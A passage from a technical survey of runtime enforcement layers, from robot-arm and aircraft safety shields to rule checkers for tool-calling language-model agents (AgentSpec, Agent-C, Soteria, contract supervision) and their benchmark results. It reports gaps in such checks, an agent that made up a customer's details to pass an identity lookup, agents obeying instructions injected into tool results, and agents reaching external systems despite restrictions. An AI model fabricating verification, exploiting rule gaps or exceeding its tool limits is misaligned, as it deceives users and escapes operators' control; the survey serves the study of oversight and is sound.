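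The check has to cover every movement the person might make, including unlikely ones. If a hand can move at 2 m/s and the robot arm needs a quarter of a second to stop, the hand can travel half a metre in that time. The arm's stopping path must therefore stay clear of everything within half a metre of the hand's starting position.

Because frequent stops slow the robot, *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested replacing or projecting the agent's actions before the failsafe planner had to step in. The 2023 study trained agents in simulation, with a virtual person who followed recorded movements, and then ran them on a real Schunk arm. The shielded agent consistently completed its reaching task. With the added corrections, the arm moved away from the person earlier, so its path was smoother and the shield intervened less. The evidence from the real arm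 is a video demonstration, which shows that the method runs on hardware but not how often it fails.

### Why the fallback matters

These layers check different things, but each has a known manoeuvre to fall back on.

| Layer | Controller it overrides | What it checks | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Human pilot | Position and velocity against a terrain map | Roll upright and pull up |
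| Safety trips on the X-62A | Learned agent or other experimental software | Over 200 flight limits | Stabilise and hand over to the safety pilot |
| Guardrails | Human pilot, in the flights so far | Altitude, position and g-force | Level 180-degree turn |
| RSS following rule | Driving software | Gap and speeds of two cars | Brake |
| Robot-arm shield | Learned agent | Where the arm and the person could be | Stop |

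The fallback makes the check manageable because, as in Simplex, the layer only has to make sure that the fallback will still work after the next command, however complicated the controller is. The agents on the X-62A had up to 8 million adjustable parameters, and the safety trips did not use any of them. Even 200 limits are easy to monitor if each applies to a quantity that sensors can measure.

But the fallback has to be safe wherever the layer uses it, which also depends on the surroundings. Pulling up is safe if the sky above is empty, which is one reason to combine ground and air collision avoidance. The level turn in Guardrails requires enough speed, but its model leaves out changes in airspeed. Some test flights lost speed rapidly, and Singletary and colleagues suggest more limits to prevent this.

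On the X-62A, the pilot is the last part of the fallback. After a safety trip, Gray said, things "still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve, and the pilot then has to fly the aircraft home. An uncrewed aircraft would also need an automatic procedure for flying home.

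## How enforcement layers for language-model agents work

Braking, pulling up and handing over to a pilot work as fallbacks because engineers can calculate their effects. A language-model agent acts by calling software tools, for example to look up an order, pay a refund or run a program, and nobody can calculate everything these calls will cause. But most current systems put a layer between the model and its tools that can refuse a call before the tool runs, and refusal is often a safe fallback. These systems guarantee that the recorded calls obey a rule, but not that the effects of those calls are safe.

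### What changes when actions are tool calls

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) describes the basic loop. The language model receives text and returns text. A runtime program searches the returned text for a tool call (the tool's name and its arguments). A second program executes the call, which may change a database, and the runtime adds the result to the model's next input.

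The layer usually checks a tool call after the model proposes it, as a post-shield does. It can't list all the safe calls in advance, as a pre-shield can for a drone's moves in a grid world, because a call can contain any order number, amount or address. The state is also much larger, because it includes the conversation and every database and outside service the tools can reach. There is also no equivalent of the water tank's known flow rates, because nobody has a list of everything a website may return or a customer may write.

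A refund tool is easier to supervise than a Python interpreter, because it takes a few arguments with known meanings, while the interpreter accepts any program. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, use functions that search the program's source code for risks such as a command that deletes files or a web address that is not on an approved list. They note that tracking how data moves through the program would make detection more accurate. Without such tracking, a check might miss an address that the program assembles from several pieces.

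### One rule, from sentence to block

Take the rule "Verify the customer's identity before reading or changing an account." Let "verified" be true when an identity check succeeds, and "access" when the agent proposes to read or change an account. In linear temporal logic, the rule is

(not access U verified) or G not access.

The first half forbids access until a check has succeeded. U also requires a check to succeed at some point, so the second half allows sessions in which the agent never accesses an account. The whole formula is a safety specification because once the agent accesses an account without a check, no later event can correct the violation. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses the same pattern for the rule that a refund may come only after a policy check.

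The safety automaton has three states: unverified, verified and error. It starts in "unverified" and stays there if a check fails or the agent does something unrelated. A successful check moves it to "verified", where it remains for the rest of the session. An access while the automaton is in "unverified" moves it to "error".

Kamath and colleagues describe a case that fits this rule, from a set of simulated customer-service tasks called τ-bench. A customer named Sofia Li wants to return a digital camera from order #W8855135. The table shows two ways the session could go.

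| Sequence | Proposed call | What happens | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Find user by email | The tool returns Sofia's user ID | Verified |
| Permitted | Get details of order #W8855135 | The tool returns the order | Verified |
| Permitted | Return the camera | The tool records the return | Verified |
| Forbidden | Find user by a mistyped email | The tool returns "user not found" | Unverified |
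| Forbidden | Get details of order #W8855135 | The layer blocks the call | Unverified |

The layer blocks the call after the model has written it in full and before the order tool receives it. It tests the step on the automaton and discards it because it leads to "error", so the order details never enter the conversation. Checking after the call would be too late to prevent changes to an account. For calls that only read data, a later check would work only if the layer could withhold the result from the model.

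This automaton has a gap, because it doesn't record whose identity the agent has verified. After identifying Sofia, the agent could open another customer's order. To close the gap, the rule has to connect the two calls:

for every time t and account a: if the agent accesses a at time t, then an identity check for the owner of a succeeded at some earlier time t′ < t.

The labels need to be defined as carefully as the formula. The τ-bench policy treats customers as identified if they give a matching email address, or a matching name and postcode, so anyone who knows Sofia's email address passes. The layer guarantees that a successful lookup preceded the access, but not that the person in the chat is Sofia.

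### AgentSpec: triggers, checks and responses

In AgentSpec, a rule specifies an event that triggers it, one or more conditions to check, and a response. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the agent might pick a new colleague with the same name. A rule for this case runs before every transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the family, and if so prompts the user to confirm.

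A rule can trigger before an action, after a change in the state, or when the agent finishes its task. The conditions are functions that return true or false, and the rule applies only if all of them return true. There are four responses:

- stop the agent;
- ask the user whether to proceed;
- execute an action that the developer has specified in advance;
- tell the model which rule it was about to break and let it plan a corrective action.

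The software hooks into LangChain, a widely used framework for building such agents, and intercepts the function that runs each step of the loop.

For the identity rule, a developer could make the rule trigger on every account access, check whether a verification has succeeded, and start one if none has. The language has no temporal operators, so the checking function has to search the session record for a successful verification. Developers can write this function in Python or have a language model write it. Either way, ordinary program code checks the order of events, and that code is harder to analyse than a formula.

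Wang and colleagues define formally when a rule applies and what each response does to the session, but they list no theorem among their contributions. Two of the four responses leave the decision to the user or the model, so a correct rule may only ensure that one of them reconsiders the call.

AgentSpec also works with Apollo, a software system for self-driving cars. One of its rules adjusts the distances for following, yielding and overtaking when the vehicle in front is closer than 10 metres. A developer set the 10-metre threshold by hand, whereas Responsibility-Sensitive Safety derives its minimum gap from the cars' speeds and braking. Apollo's own planner still drives the car, so the AgentSpec rule is not the car's only protection.

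### Agent-C: a solver inside the generation loop

Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, has a rule language with expressions such as Before, After and Forall. Its rules can refer to the arguments of a call, the results of earlier calls and the current contents of the tools' databases. One version of the identity rule allows the agent to get an order's details only if it has already looked up a user by email, the lookup succeeded, the order exists, and the order belongs to that user. The last condition prevents the agent from getting the details of another customer's order. The rule needs a further clause to cover identification by name and postcode, which the policy also permits.

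With an open-weight model, Agent-C supervises the call while the model is still writing it:

1. The model generates the name of a tool.
2. It generates the arguments one by one. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C deletes that argument and lets the model try again.
3. When the call is complete, Agent-C fetches the database values that the rules mention and translates the rules, the session so far and the new call into first-order logic.
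4. A solver determines whether the resulting formula is satisfiable. If it is, the tool runs. Otherwise, Agent-C goes back to the point before the tool's name and the model generates a different call.

Companies that offer models over the internet don't reveal all the probabilities needed for this. For those models, Agent-C checks each finished call and prompts the model again if the call fails the check. Both versions limit the number of attempts, after which the model receives an error message.

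The formula in step 4 is satisfiable if at least one continuation of the session obeys all the rules. Requiring that every continuation obey them would be too strict, because an agent can almost always break a rule later on. Kamath and colleagues state two theorems:

- If the session so far complies with the rules and the procedure returns a tool call, the session with that call added also complies.
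- Every session that ends with the normal end marker complies with the rules.

The second theorem does not cover sessions that end with an error marker, for example because the agent never closed a file it had opened. Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process changes the databases while the agent is running. If another program reassigns an order between the layer's check and the agent's call, the layer will have approved the call based on outdated information.

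Both theorems concern the formula, which may differ from the policy it is meant to express. In another τ-bench case, a customer tries to divert a refund to a PayPal account, although the policy permits only the original payment method or an existing gift card. Agent-C's rule blocks this, but for gift cards it checks only that the payment identifier contains the text "gift_card". An identifier for somebody else's gift card would therefore pass unless the refund tool performs its own check.

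### Contracts with the environment

Xiao and colleagues write rules as contracts, each with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. For example, the assumption may be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee that the agent pays refunds only within the authorised limit. Separating the two helps an operator find out whether the agent or its environment caused a problem.

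Both parts are formulas in linear temporal logic for finite traces, and each corresponds to an automaton. The symbols in the formulas come from a fixed list of tests that need no language model. These tests check, for example, whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an argument or result matches a pattern, and how often the agent has made a certain call. The layer can also store a fact, such as the ID of the verified customer, and compare it with an argument of a later call. An engineer could enforce the identity rule for each customer separately by adding such a comparison to the formula above.

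The layer blocks a call that would permanently violate a guarantee or an assumption. Suppose the refund limit is $42 and the agent, after obtaining approval, proposes a refund of $50. No later event could make the session comply again, so the layer rejects the call and removes it from the record. Depending on the contract, it may instead redirect the agent to a safe alternative or involve a human. The model receives an explanation such as "the action issue_refund was rejected: call check_policy first".

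Rules that require something to happen later are harder to enforce. If one tool must be called directly after another, the layer can reject any other call. If a confirmation only has to follow at some point, no single call violates the rule. The layer therefore reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the confirmation is still missing.

The same software can check recordings of past sessions. Xiao and colleagues' one proposition states that, when the guarantee is a safety property and a complete session satisfies the assumption, the final evaluation reports a violation if and only if the step-by-step evaluation reports one at some point. This shows that the two uses of a contract agree, but not that the contract is adequate or that the agent's actions are harmless.

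The proposition describes exact verdicts, but the implementation can be slower to reach them. To save time, the software doesn't build the complete automaton. It keeps a formula for what the agent still has to do and simplifies it after each event. Every violation it reports is real, but the report may come some time after the violation became unavoidable. For instance, the remaining formula could require the agent both to close an account eventually and never to close it. That is impossible, but the software may not report the violation until a later event makes the formula simplify to "false".

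### Soteria: a plan verified in advance

In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the language model writes a plan that specifies the tool calls, their order and the conditions for choosing between branches. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, checks the plan before the agent calls any tools.

In the paper's example, a passenger wants to cancel a reservation. The airline permits this within 24 hours of booking, and only if the passenger hasn't yet flown any part of the trip. The model's first plan looks up the reservation, calculates the hours since booking, and cancels if there are 24 or fewer. Dafny rejects the plan because it could cancel without checking whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. The model receives a description of the error and revises the plan. In the main experiments, it could retry up to eight times.

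Dafny checks the plan before the tool results exist, so it uses tool contracts, which state what must be true before a call and what will be true of its result. If the contract for the time calculation guarantees only that the result is a number, the plan needs a branch for every possible number. Dafny checks that every call meets its tool's conditions, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path to an end point obeys all the rules.

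Each proof therefore covers a single plan and shows that any execution following that plan obeys the rules. The proof relies on three assumptions listed by He and colleagues: the tool contracts describe the tools correctly, any judgements the plan leaves to the language model meet their stated conditions, and the plan contains no loops. The model is not guaranteed to find a plan that passes. If the retries run out, Soteria continues with the best partly verified plan.

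A monitor also checks every call during execution. In the default mode, the agent sees the remaining steps of the plan but may make other calls if they break no rule. In the strict mode, it may make only calls the plan provides for. If a passenger asks to cancel one reservation and look up another, the default mode permits the unplanned lookup during the cancellation, but the strict mode blocks it.

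The monitor also compares each tool's result with the tool's contract and aborts the session if they don't match. Like Fulton and Platzer's model monitor, this check detects errors only after they occur, so it cannot prevent the call's effects. Rules that depend on a call's result have the same limitation.

The identity rule again shows how much depends on the wording. He and colleagues list 33 rules for the retail tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Six of them require an identity lookup before the agent cancels, changes, returns or exchanges an order. As printed, in slightly abbreviated notation, any earlier lookup satisfies these six rules, even one that found nobody. None of the 33 requires a lookup before the agent reads a customer's profile, so an agent can follow them all and still read an account without verifying anyone's identity, unless a tool contract prevents it. When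 He and colleagues checked the list against the policy, they looked for rules about actions that change data.

### When the block comes too late

Suppose a bank has two rules. An agent that freezes an account must close it before the session ends, and it may close an account only after a supervisor approves. The agent freezes an account and asks for approval to close it, but the supervisor refuses. A layer that checks calls will correctly block the closure, but the account is still frozen, and the agent cannot satisfy the first rule unless the supervisor reverses the decision.

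A classical shield computed from both rules would have prevented this. It treats the refusal as a possible move by the environment and so blocks the freeze until the supervisor has approved. The systems for language-model agents handle the freeze differently:

- AgentSpec blocks it only if a developer anticipated this case and wrote a condition for it.
- Agent-C allows it, because there is a continuation in which the supervisor approves. If the supervisor refuses, the session ends with the error marker, which the second theorem doesn't cover.
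- Contract supervision allows it as well if each rule is a separate contract, because the layer checks contracts independently and each can still be satisfied.
- Soteria's verifier rejects any plan that freezes the account first, provided that the tool contract allows for a refusal. It accepts a plan that asks for approval first. In the default mode, however, the agent can depart from the plan and freeze the account anyway.

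If the second rule prohibited all closures, Agent-C would block the freeze, because no continuation could satisfy both rules. Separate contracts would still allow the freeze. Xiao and colleagues test their contracts for conflicts beforehand, but the contracts pass if any session can satisfy all of them, and a session without a freeze does.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies. They describe runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce rules on these agents, but find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

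| Design | Specification | Labelling | Environment model | Look-ahead | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical shield | Temporal logic | Map from states and actions to symbols | Abstraction that allows all real behaviour | Unlimited, against the worst case | A safe action, which always exists in the winning region |
| AgentSpec | Triggers, conditions and responses | Functions written by developers or a language model | None | None, unless a condition includes it | Stop, ask the user, run a set action or let the model replan |
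| Agent-C | First-order rules about calls | Arguments, earlier results and database queries | None, but it reads the current state | Whether some continuation obeys all rules | Generate another call, then report an error |
| Contract supervision | Temporal logic for finite traces | Fixed tests of calls, results and counters | Assumptions, but no model of what calls cause | Whether each contract can still be satisfied | Block, redirect or involve a human |
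| Soteria | First-order rules and tool contracts | Arguments, results and the origin of data | Promised results of each tool | All paths through a verified plan | Remaining steps of the plan, then the model's own reasoning |

### Systems that model what may happen next

Soteria comes closest to modelling the environment. Its tool contracts resemble an abstraction of the environment, but they cover only the tools, and only the properties that somebody wrote down. A cancellation contract may specify that the reservation's status will change to "cancelled" but omit that the passenger will also lose a hotel booking tied to the flight. The proof would still hold despite that loss.

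ProbGuard, by the AgentSpec researchers and one other colleague, uses probabilities instead. According to Xiao and colleagues and He and colleagues, it learns a Markov chain from the agent's behaviour, estimates the risk of a future violation, and intervenes when the risk exceeds a threshold. Unlike an MDP, a Markov chain contains no choices by the agent. It describes how this agent tends to behave in this environment, so replacing the language model would probably require learning a new chain. ProbGuard can warn of a violation several steps ahead, but it depends on estimates, like the learned shields discussed earlier.

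### Who writes the rules, and which software exists

All of these systems still require the policy to be formalised. Language models can write a first draft, and all four projects use them for this in some form. Xiao and colleagues translate each draft formula back into ordinary language for a person to review. Each of their three sets of tasks took He and colleagues a few hours, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the output. They still had to correct wrong rules and add missing ones while auditing their results. Review matters because a faulty formula can look valid. On one benchmark cited by Dantas and colleagues, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

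Companies also publish software for supervising tool calls. Xiao and colleagues' implementation developed from Sponsio, an open-source program by Sponsio Labs. Two of the three authors are affiliated with that company. Invariant Guardrails, from Invariant Labs, searches the session for patterns such as one call followed by another. Xiao and colleagues point out that Invariant Guardrails has no formal semantics and doesn't check whether rules conflict.

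NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails can also intercept every tool call, but intercepting calls doesn't make a layer deterministic. In the configuration that He and colleagues tested, it sends a second request to a language model, which judges whether the call complies with the policy. Such a layer is easy to install because it needs no formal rules, but the model's judgement comes without proof that the call complies.

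## Tests of enforcement layers on language-model agents

In studies published since late 2025, enforcement layers with formal rules removed all or nearly all rule violations by language-model agents. The agents usually completed about as many tasks as they did without the layers, or more. In a March 2026 study, a layer intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. This result may not contradict the others, because that study used a small language model to do the checking, its agents were weak even without a layer, and its researchers counted violations differently.

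### Blocked actions and safe tasks

The interception rate is the share of forbidden actions that a layer stops before they take effect. The safe success rate is the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking any rule on the way. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, calculate it over n sessions as

safe success rate = (1/n) Σ rewardᵢ · (1 − violationᵢ).

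Here rewardᵢ is 1 if session i leaves the database in the right state, and violationᵢ is 1 if the agent broke at least one rule during that session.

A layer that blocks every call scores perfectly on intercepting forbidden actions but zero on task completion. Long sessions give the agent more chances to break a rule. If a layer stops each forbidden call with probability 0.94, independently, and the agent proposes ten, the probability that the layer stops all ten is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%.

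Dantas and colleagues cite a study of household agents in which runtime monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%. We can't tell from that figure alone how many chores the agents finished safely.

### The verifier tax

Sah and colleagues used 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. They tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three architectures:

- Tool-Calling has no layer, so every call the model proposes runs immediately.
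- In Triad, the same model plans, acts and verifies in turn. The verifier applies general criteria, such as whether the agent has checked the customer's identity.
- Triad-Safety works the same way, but the verifier's instructions also contain the rules of the airline or shop.

When the verifier rejects a call, the acting model receives the reason and tries again. After three rejections in a row, the last proposed call goes through, so this layer doesn't strictly enforce anything. A rejected call went through in only 28 sessions. Each combination of task, model and architecture ran three times, for a total of 2,970 sessions.

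| Model | Architecture | Airline: completed | Airline: completed safely | Retail: completed | Retail: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Tool-Calling | 22.7% | 0.0% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Triad | 25.3% | 0.7% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Triad-Safety | 23.3% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Tool-Calling | 28.7% | 0.7% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Triad | 26.0% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 4.4% |
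| GLM-4-9B | Triad-Safety | 25.3% | 4.7% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success rates were low even without the verifier, between 0 and 2.6%. The verifier raised them slightly for GLM-4-9B and made almost no difference for GPT-OSS-20B. The "tax" in the paper's title is mostly extra computation. Sessions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as sessions without one.

According to Sah and colleagues, agents rarely recover after a block. They give recovery rates from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on simpler tasks down to nearly 0 in retail. For that model, the retail figure rests on just three sessions in which the verifier had blocked a safety violation. The 21% also looks less alarming next to the model's overall results. With Triad-Safety, GPT-OSS-20B completed 23.3% of all airline tasks, so a session with a block was almost as likely to succeed as any other. (Recovery here means completing the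 task at all, even if the agent breaks a rule in doing so.)

Across all sessions with a verifier, agents completed 21.3% of tasks when there were no rejections or tool errors, 18.7% when there were only rejections, and 7.7% when there were both. This comparison also suggests that rejections alone reduced task completion only slightly.

Allowing more turns didn't help much either. In a separate set of retail runs with GPT-OSS-20B, raising the limit from 15 to 30 turns increased the success rate from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it to 80 did not increase it further.

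### An identity check with invented details

The most common violation in retail, by far, was using an identifier without a proper source. It occurred in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail sessions. In one example, a customer hesitates to identify himself, and the agent makes up the details for the identity check. The lookup succeeds, and the agent continues as if it had verified the customer.

This is a labelling failure, like the stuck water gauge. The session satisfies the formula for the identity rule because the lookup succeeded and came before the access. But the record carries the label "identity verified" when the identity was not actually verified.

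The verifier had little chance of catching this because its instructions were to approve every tool that searches for a customer. Without that rule, no identity check could begin. The 94.1% interception rate for GPT-OSS-20B in retail therefore probably excludes these lookups. If it included them, the verifier would have rejected several thousand proposals in that model's retail sessions. But the whole study recorded only about 2,400 runs of consecutive rejections, over 95% of which contained only one rejection.

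The count of violations may also be too high. The study's definition of a violation includes identifiers "not grounded in retrieved environment state", which, read literally, covers an order number that the customer typed in and no tool had returned. A script counted the violations, and GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models under test, cross-checked the script's labels. If the script applied the definition literally, some of the near-zero safe success rates are an artefact of that definition.

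Sah and colleagues propose a "strict grounding gate", ordinary program code that accepts an identifier only if an earlier tool call returned it. For the first lookup, the gate would also have to accept what the customer typed. It would then stop an agent from using invented details, but a customer could still enter someone else's details.

Agent-C's identity rule would also help, because it ties each order to the customer found by the lookup. An agent that invented a customer could open a real customer's order only if the invented details happened to match the order's owner.

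### Results with formal rules

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the same numbers of τ-bench retail and airline tasks. Their "conformance" is the share of sessions in which the agent broke no rule. Their "utility" counts only tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule, so it is the same as the safe success rate. The following results are for retail.

| Model | Conformance without a layer | Safe success without a layer | Conformance with Agent-C | Safe success with Agent-C |
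|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5% | 11.3% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 100% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 100% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 100% | 80.5% |

Small models gained the most from an enforcement layer, probably because they broke the rules most often without one. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-8B's safe success rate rose from 12.0% to 39.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose only from 42.0% to 43.5%.

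Qwen3-8B is slightly smaller than GLM-4-9B, so size alone doesn't explain the low numbers in the verifier-tax study. The simulated customers may explain part of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customers in the Agent-C tests, while the verifier-tax study used Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. A poor simulator may withhold information the agent needs or take the conversation off task.

The 100% conformance is less informative than the safe success rate, because an agent that gives up also conforms. Agent-C's theorems already predict full conformance, so the tests mainly confirm that the software works, as do tests of shields in simulators that match the shields' models.

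To measure harm, Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 extra tasks for each domain. In these tasks, the user asks for something the policy forbids. Without an enforcement layer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 5 of the 17 retail tasks (29.4%). With Agent-C, no model did so in either domain. But a session counts as harmful only if the agent also breaks a rule, so 100% conformance implies 0% harm by definition, and the measure excludes any damage that breaks no rule.

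He and colleagues compared Soteria with three other layers: NeMo Guardrails, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which also checks calls against written rules. They used 164 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long procedures, for a total of 207. From Toolathlon, they chose tasks involving files, documents and the command line. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models tested. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed, then the share completed safely.

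| Layer | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0%, 52.0% | 53.5%, 46.5% | 30.2%, 11.6% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 70.0%, 54.0% | 43.0%, 38.6% | 20.9%, 9.3% |
| AgentSpec | 62.0%, 56.0% | 44.7%, 37.7% | 27.9%, 9.3% |
| Agent Behavioral Contracts | 56.0%, 50.0% | 35.1%, 29.8% | 20.9%, 4.7% |
| Soteria | 88.0%, 88.0% | 90.4%, 90.4% | 18.6%, 18.6% |

In retail, Soteria nearly doubled the number of tasks the agent completed safely, while the three other layers reduced it. That reduction fits the term "verifier tax" better than the results of the study that coined it. On Toolathlon, the agent also completed the most tasks safely with Soteria. It finished more tasks overall without a layer, but it broke rules to finish over half of them.

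These comparisons are somewhat biased toward the new systems, because in both studies the researchers ran the competing layers themselves, and He and colleagues corrected Soteria's rules while auditing the results. Each task in the main comparison also ran only once per model. Still, a gap of more than 40 percentage points across 114 retail tasks is too large to be due to chance.

### Stopping an agent and steering it

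Soteria's advantage seems to come from what the agent sees after a call is blocked. He et al. tested this on the airline tasks by adding one component at a time. With verified plans but no monitor to block calls, Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of tasks, but only 38% safely. With the monitor, it still completed 62%, all safely. For GPT-5.4-mini, the monitor raised the safe success rate from 50% to 60%. In both cases, the blocked agent could look up the remaining steps of its plan and continue.

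The timing of the intervention also matters. Kamath and colleagues tested two versions of Agent-C on Qwen3-8B, one that intervenes while the model is writing a call and one that intervenes after the call is written. Both had 100% conformance. In retail, the safe success rate was 42.1% with the earlier intervention and 36.5% with the later one. The earlier intervention also used up to 54% fewer output tokens.

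*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) checks the model's reasoning before the model proposes a tool call. The software periodically extracts facts from the reasoning, such as which steps the model treats as complete, and tests them with program code. If the code finds a violation, the model returns to that point and receives an explanation. After five failed corrections, it gives no answer.

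On the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, in a mode without a simulated customer, this raised Qwen3-30B's completion rate from 32% to 87%. The benchmark scores only the outcome, so these figures don't measure how often the agent completed tasks safely. The guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes in extracting the facts, a step often done by a language model. As with the identity check, the code can be correct and still receive wrong input.

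A live test by Xiao and colleagues shows how much the choice of checker matters. They used SOPBench, which covers seven kinds of customer service and includes both tasks that the rules permit and tasks that they forbid. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the agent in every row of the table.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks prevented | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | none |
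| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| Contract supervision | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The second language model prevented as many forbidden tasks as the contracts, but it also blocked most of the permitted ones. Writing the rules into the prompt worked well when there were few rules. With ten or more constraints, the agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks using this method, compared with all of them under contract supervision.

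With a weaker agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt prevented 45% of forbidden tasks instead of 94%. The contracts still prevented 98%, but the agent completed only 68% of permitted tasks instead of 90%. As in the other results, a deterministic layer can enforce its rules whatever model the agent uses, but how much work gets done still depends on the model. In the healthcare tasks, for instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes didn't try again after a block, even though it had received an explanation and was allowed to retry.

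Steering can raise costs and lengthen sessions. Soteria makes a new plan at every turn of a conversation, which raised the cost of a retail task from $0.37 to $0.64 with Claude Opus 4.6 and from about $0.04 to $0.15 with GPT-5.4-mini. On Toolathlon, where one plan per task is enough, Soteria cut the cost with Opus by more than half. Agent-C made sessions with Qwen3-32B 44% longer on average.

### What counts as a violation

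Whether a safe success rate is zero can depend on a single rule. Xiao and colleagues applied their contracts to 4,464 recorded τ²-bench sessions, in which four models each attempted every task four times. Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. When the attempts also had to be free of violations, the figure was 0% in all three domains.

The main cause was a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke it in 97% to 99% of its successful sessions. Without this rule, its scores in the three domains were 59%, 26% and 19%. A shop may have good reasons for the rule, but breaking it is less serious than giving a stranger access to an account. Safe success rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies count the same violations.

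Missing rules distort the figures in the other direction. Agent-C and Soteria measure conformance with the rules that their developers wrote down, so a missing rule never counts against them. SOPBench has its own labels for unsafe sessions, which provide an outside standard. Among 5,435 recorded unsafe sessions, the contracts of Xiao and colleagues caught 75.1%. Perfect information about whether the forbidden action had succeeded, the most influential label, would have raised this only to 75.4%. Most of the remaining quarter escaped because no contract covered them. (The 98% in the live test is not directly comparable, since it includes tasks that the agent refused by itself.)

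Rules about tool calls also cannot prevent every kind of harm. AgentDojo tests whether agents follow malicious instructions hidden in tool results. In recorded sessions with 22 models, the attacks succeeded 18.0% of the time, and the contracts would have reduced this to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks that the contracts missed, the agent made no malicious call but did harm in other ways, such as abandoning its task or repeating false information to the user. Because the sessions were recorded, the test cannot show what the agents would have done after a call was blocked.

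The following table compares the conditions of the main tests.

| Test | Agents | Who or what checks | Origin of the rules | What counts as a violation | After a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier tax | Two small open-weight models | The same language model | Written by hand, as instructions | Missing identity check or confirmation, or an identifier without a source | Up to three attempts, then the call goes through |
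| Agent-C | Three Qwen3 models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Solver | Encoded by the researchers | A broken formal rule | The model generates another call |
| Soteria | GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | Program verifier and monitor | Drafted by a language model, corrected by people | A broken formal rule or tool contract | The agent sees the rest of its plan |
| Contract supervision, live test | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | Temporal formulas | Compiled from the benchmark's procedures | Completing a task that the benchmark forbids | The agent receives an explanation |
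| interwhen | Qwen3-30B, among others | Program code | Generated by a language model | A broken rule in the reasoning or the calls | Up to five corrections, then no answer |

The two sets of results are compatible. The verifier-tax study shows that a weak model gains little from checking its own calls and that a successful lookup is poor evidence of identity, but it doesn't show that enforcement in general prevents agents from finishing their work. The other studies show that a deterministic layer can improve safe completion when the rules are stated precisely and the agent gets help finding a permitted action. Nobody has yet tested all the layers with the same models, simulated customers and definition of a violation, so it is unclear how much each difference between the studies affects the results.

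All of these benchmarks fix the agent's tools in advance, though deployments may not. In 2026, developers disclosed that agents had reached external systems despite rule-based restrictions or through misconfigured test environments.

### Can language models write the rules?

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck. Their main evidence is the planning-language benchmark mentioned earlier, on which only about a quarter to a third of translations had the right meaning. The target language, PDDL, describes a planning problem's starting situation, possible actions and goal. A rule such as "Verify the customer before reading an account" is shorter and has a different form, so the error rate for such rules could be quite different.

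The review warns against relying on single figures like this one. Seven of its nine principal claims have the lowest certainty rating, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different numbers. Each of the seven rests on only one or two studies in narrow domains. The review also notes that its conclusion about the verifier tax depends on a single study and needs independent replication.

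Some newer results with stronger models are more encouraging. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's rules from the text of the retail policy. In their test, which covered only this policy and one agent, Qwen3-8B, the generated rules led to the same conformance and safe success rate as the handwritten ones, although they contained some unnecessary checks. The large gain in telecom that Bhat and colleagues report also came from checks that a language model generated from a policy.

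These results measure finished tasks, not translation error rates, so they don't replace the figures from the PDDL benchmark. A mistranslated rule doesn't affect the score if no test task triggers it.

A proof can reduce the amount of text that people have to check. In one version of interwhen, the language model writes a formal specification of the policy, then the checking code, and then a proof that the code matches the specification. The proof assistant Lean verifies the proof, so a reviewer needs to read only the specification. The reviewer must still judge whether the specification means the same as the policy, because the policy is written in ordinary language and Lean cannot compare the two.

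## The dispute over guarantees for open-ended agents

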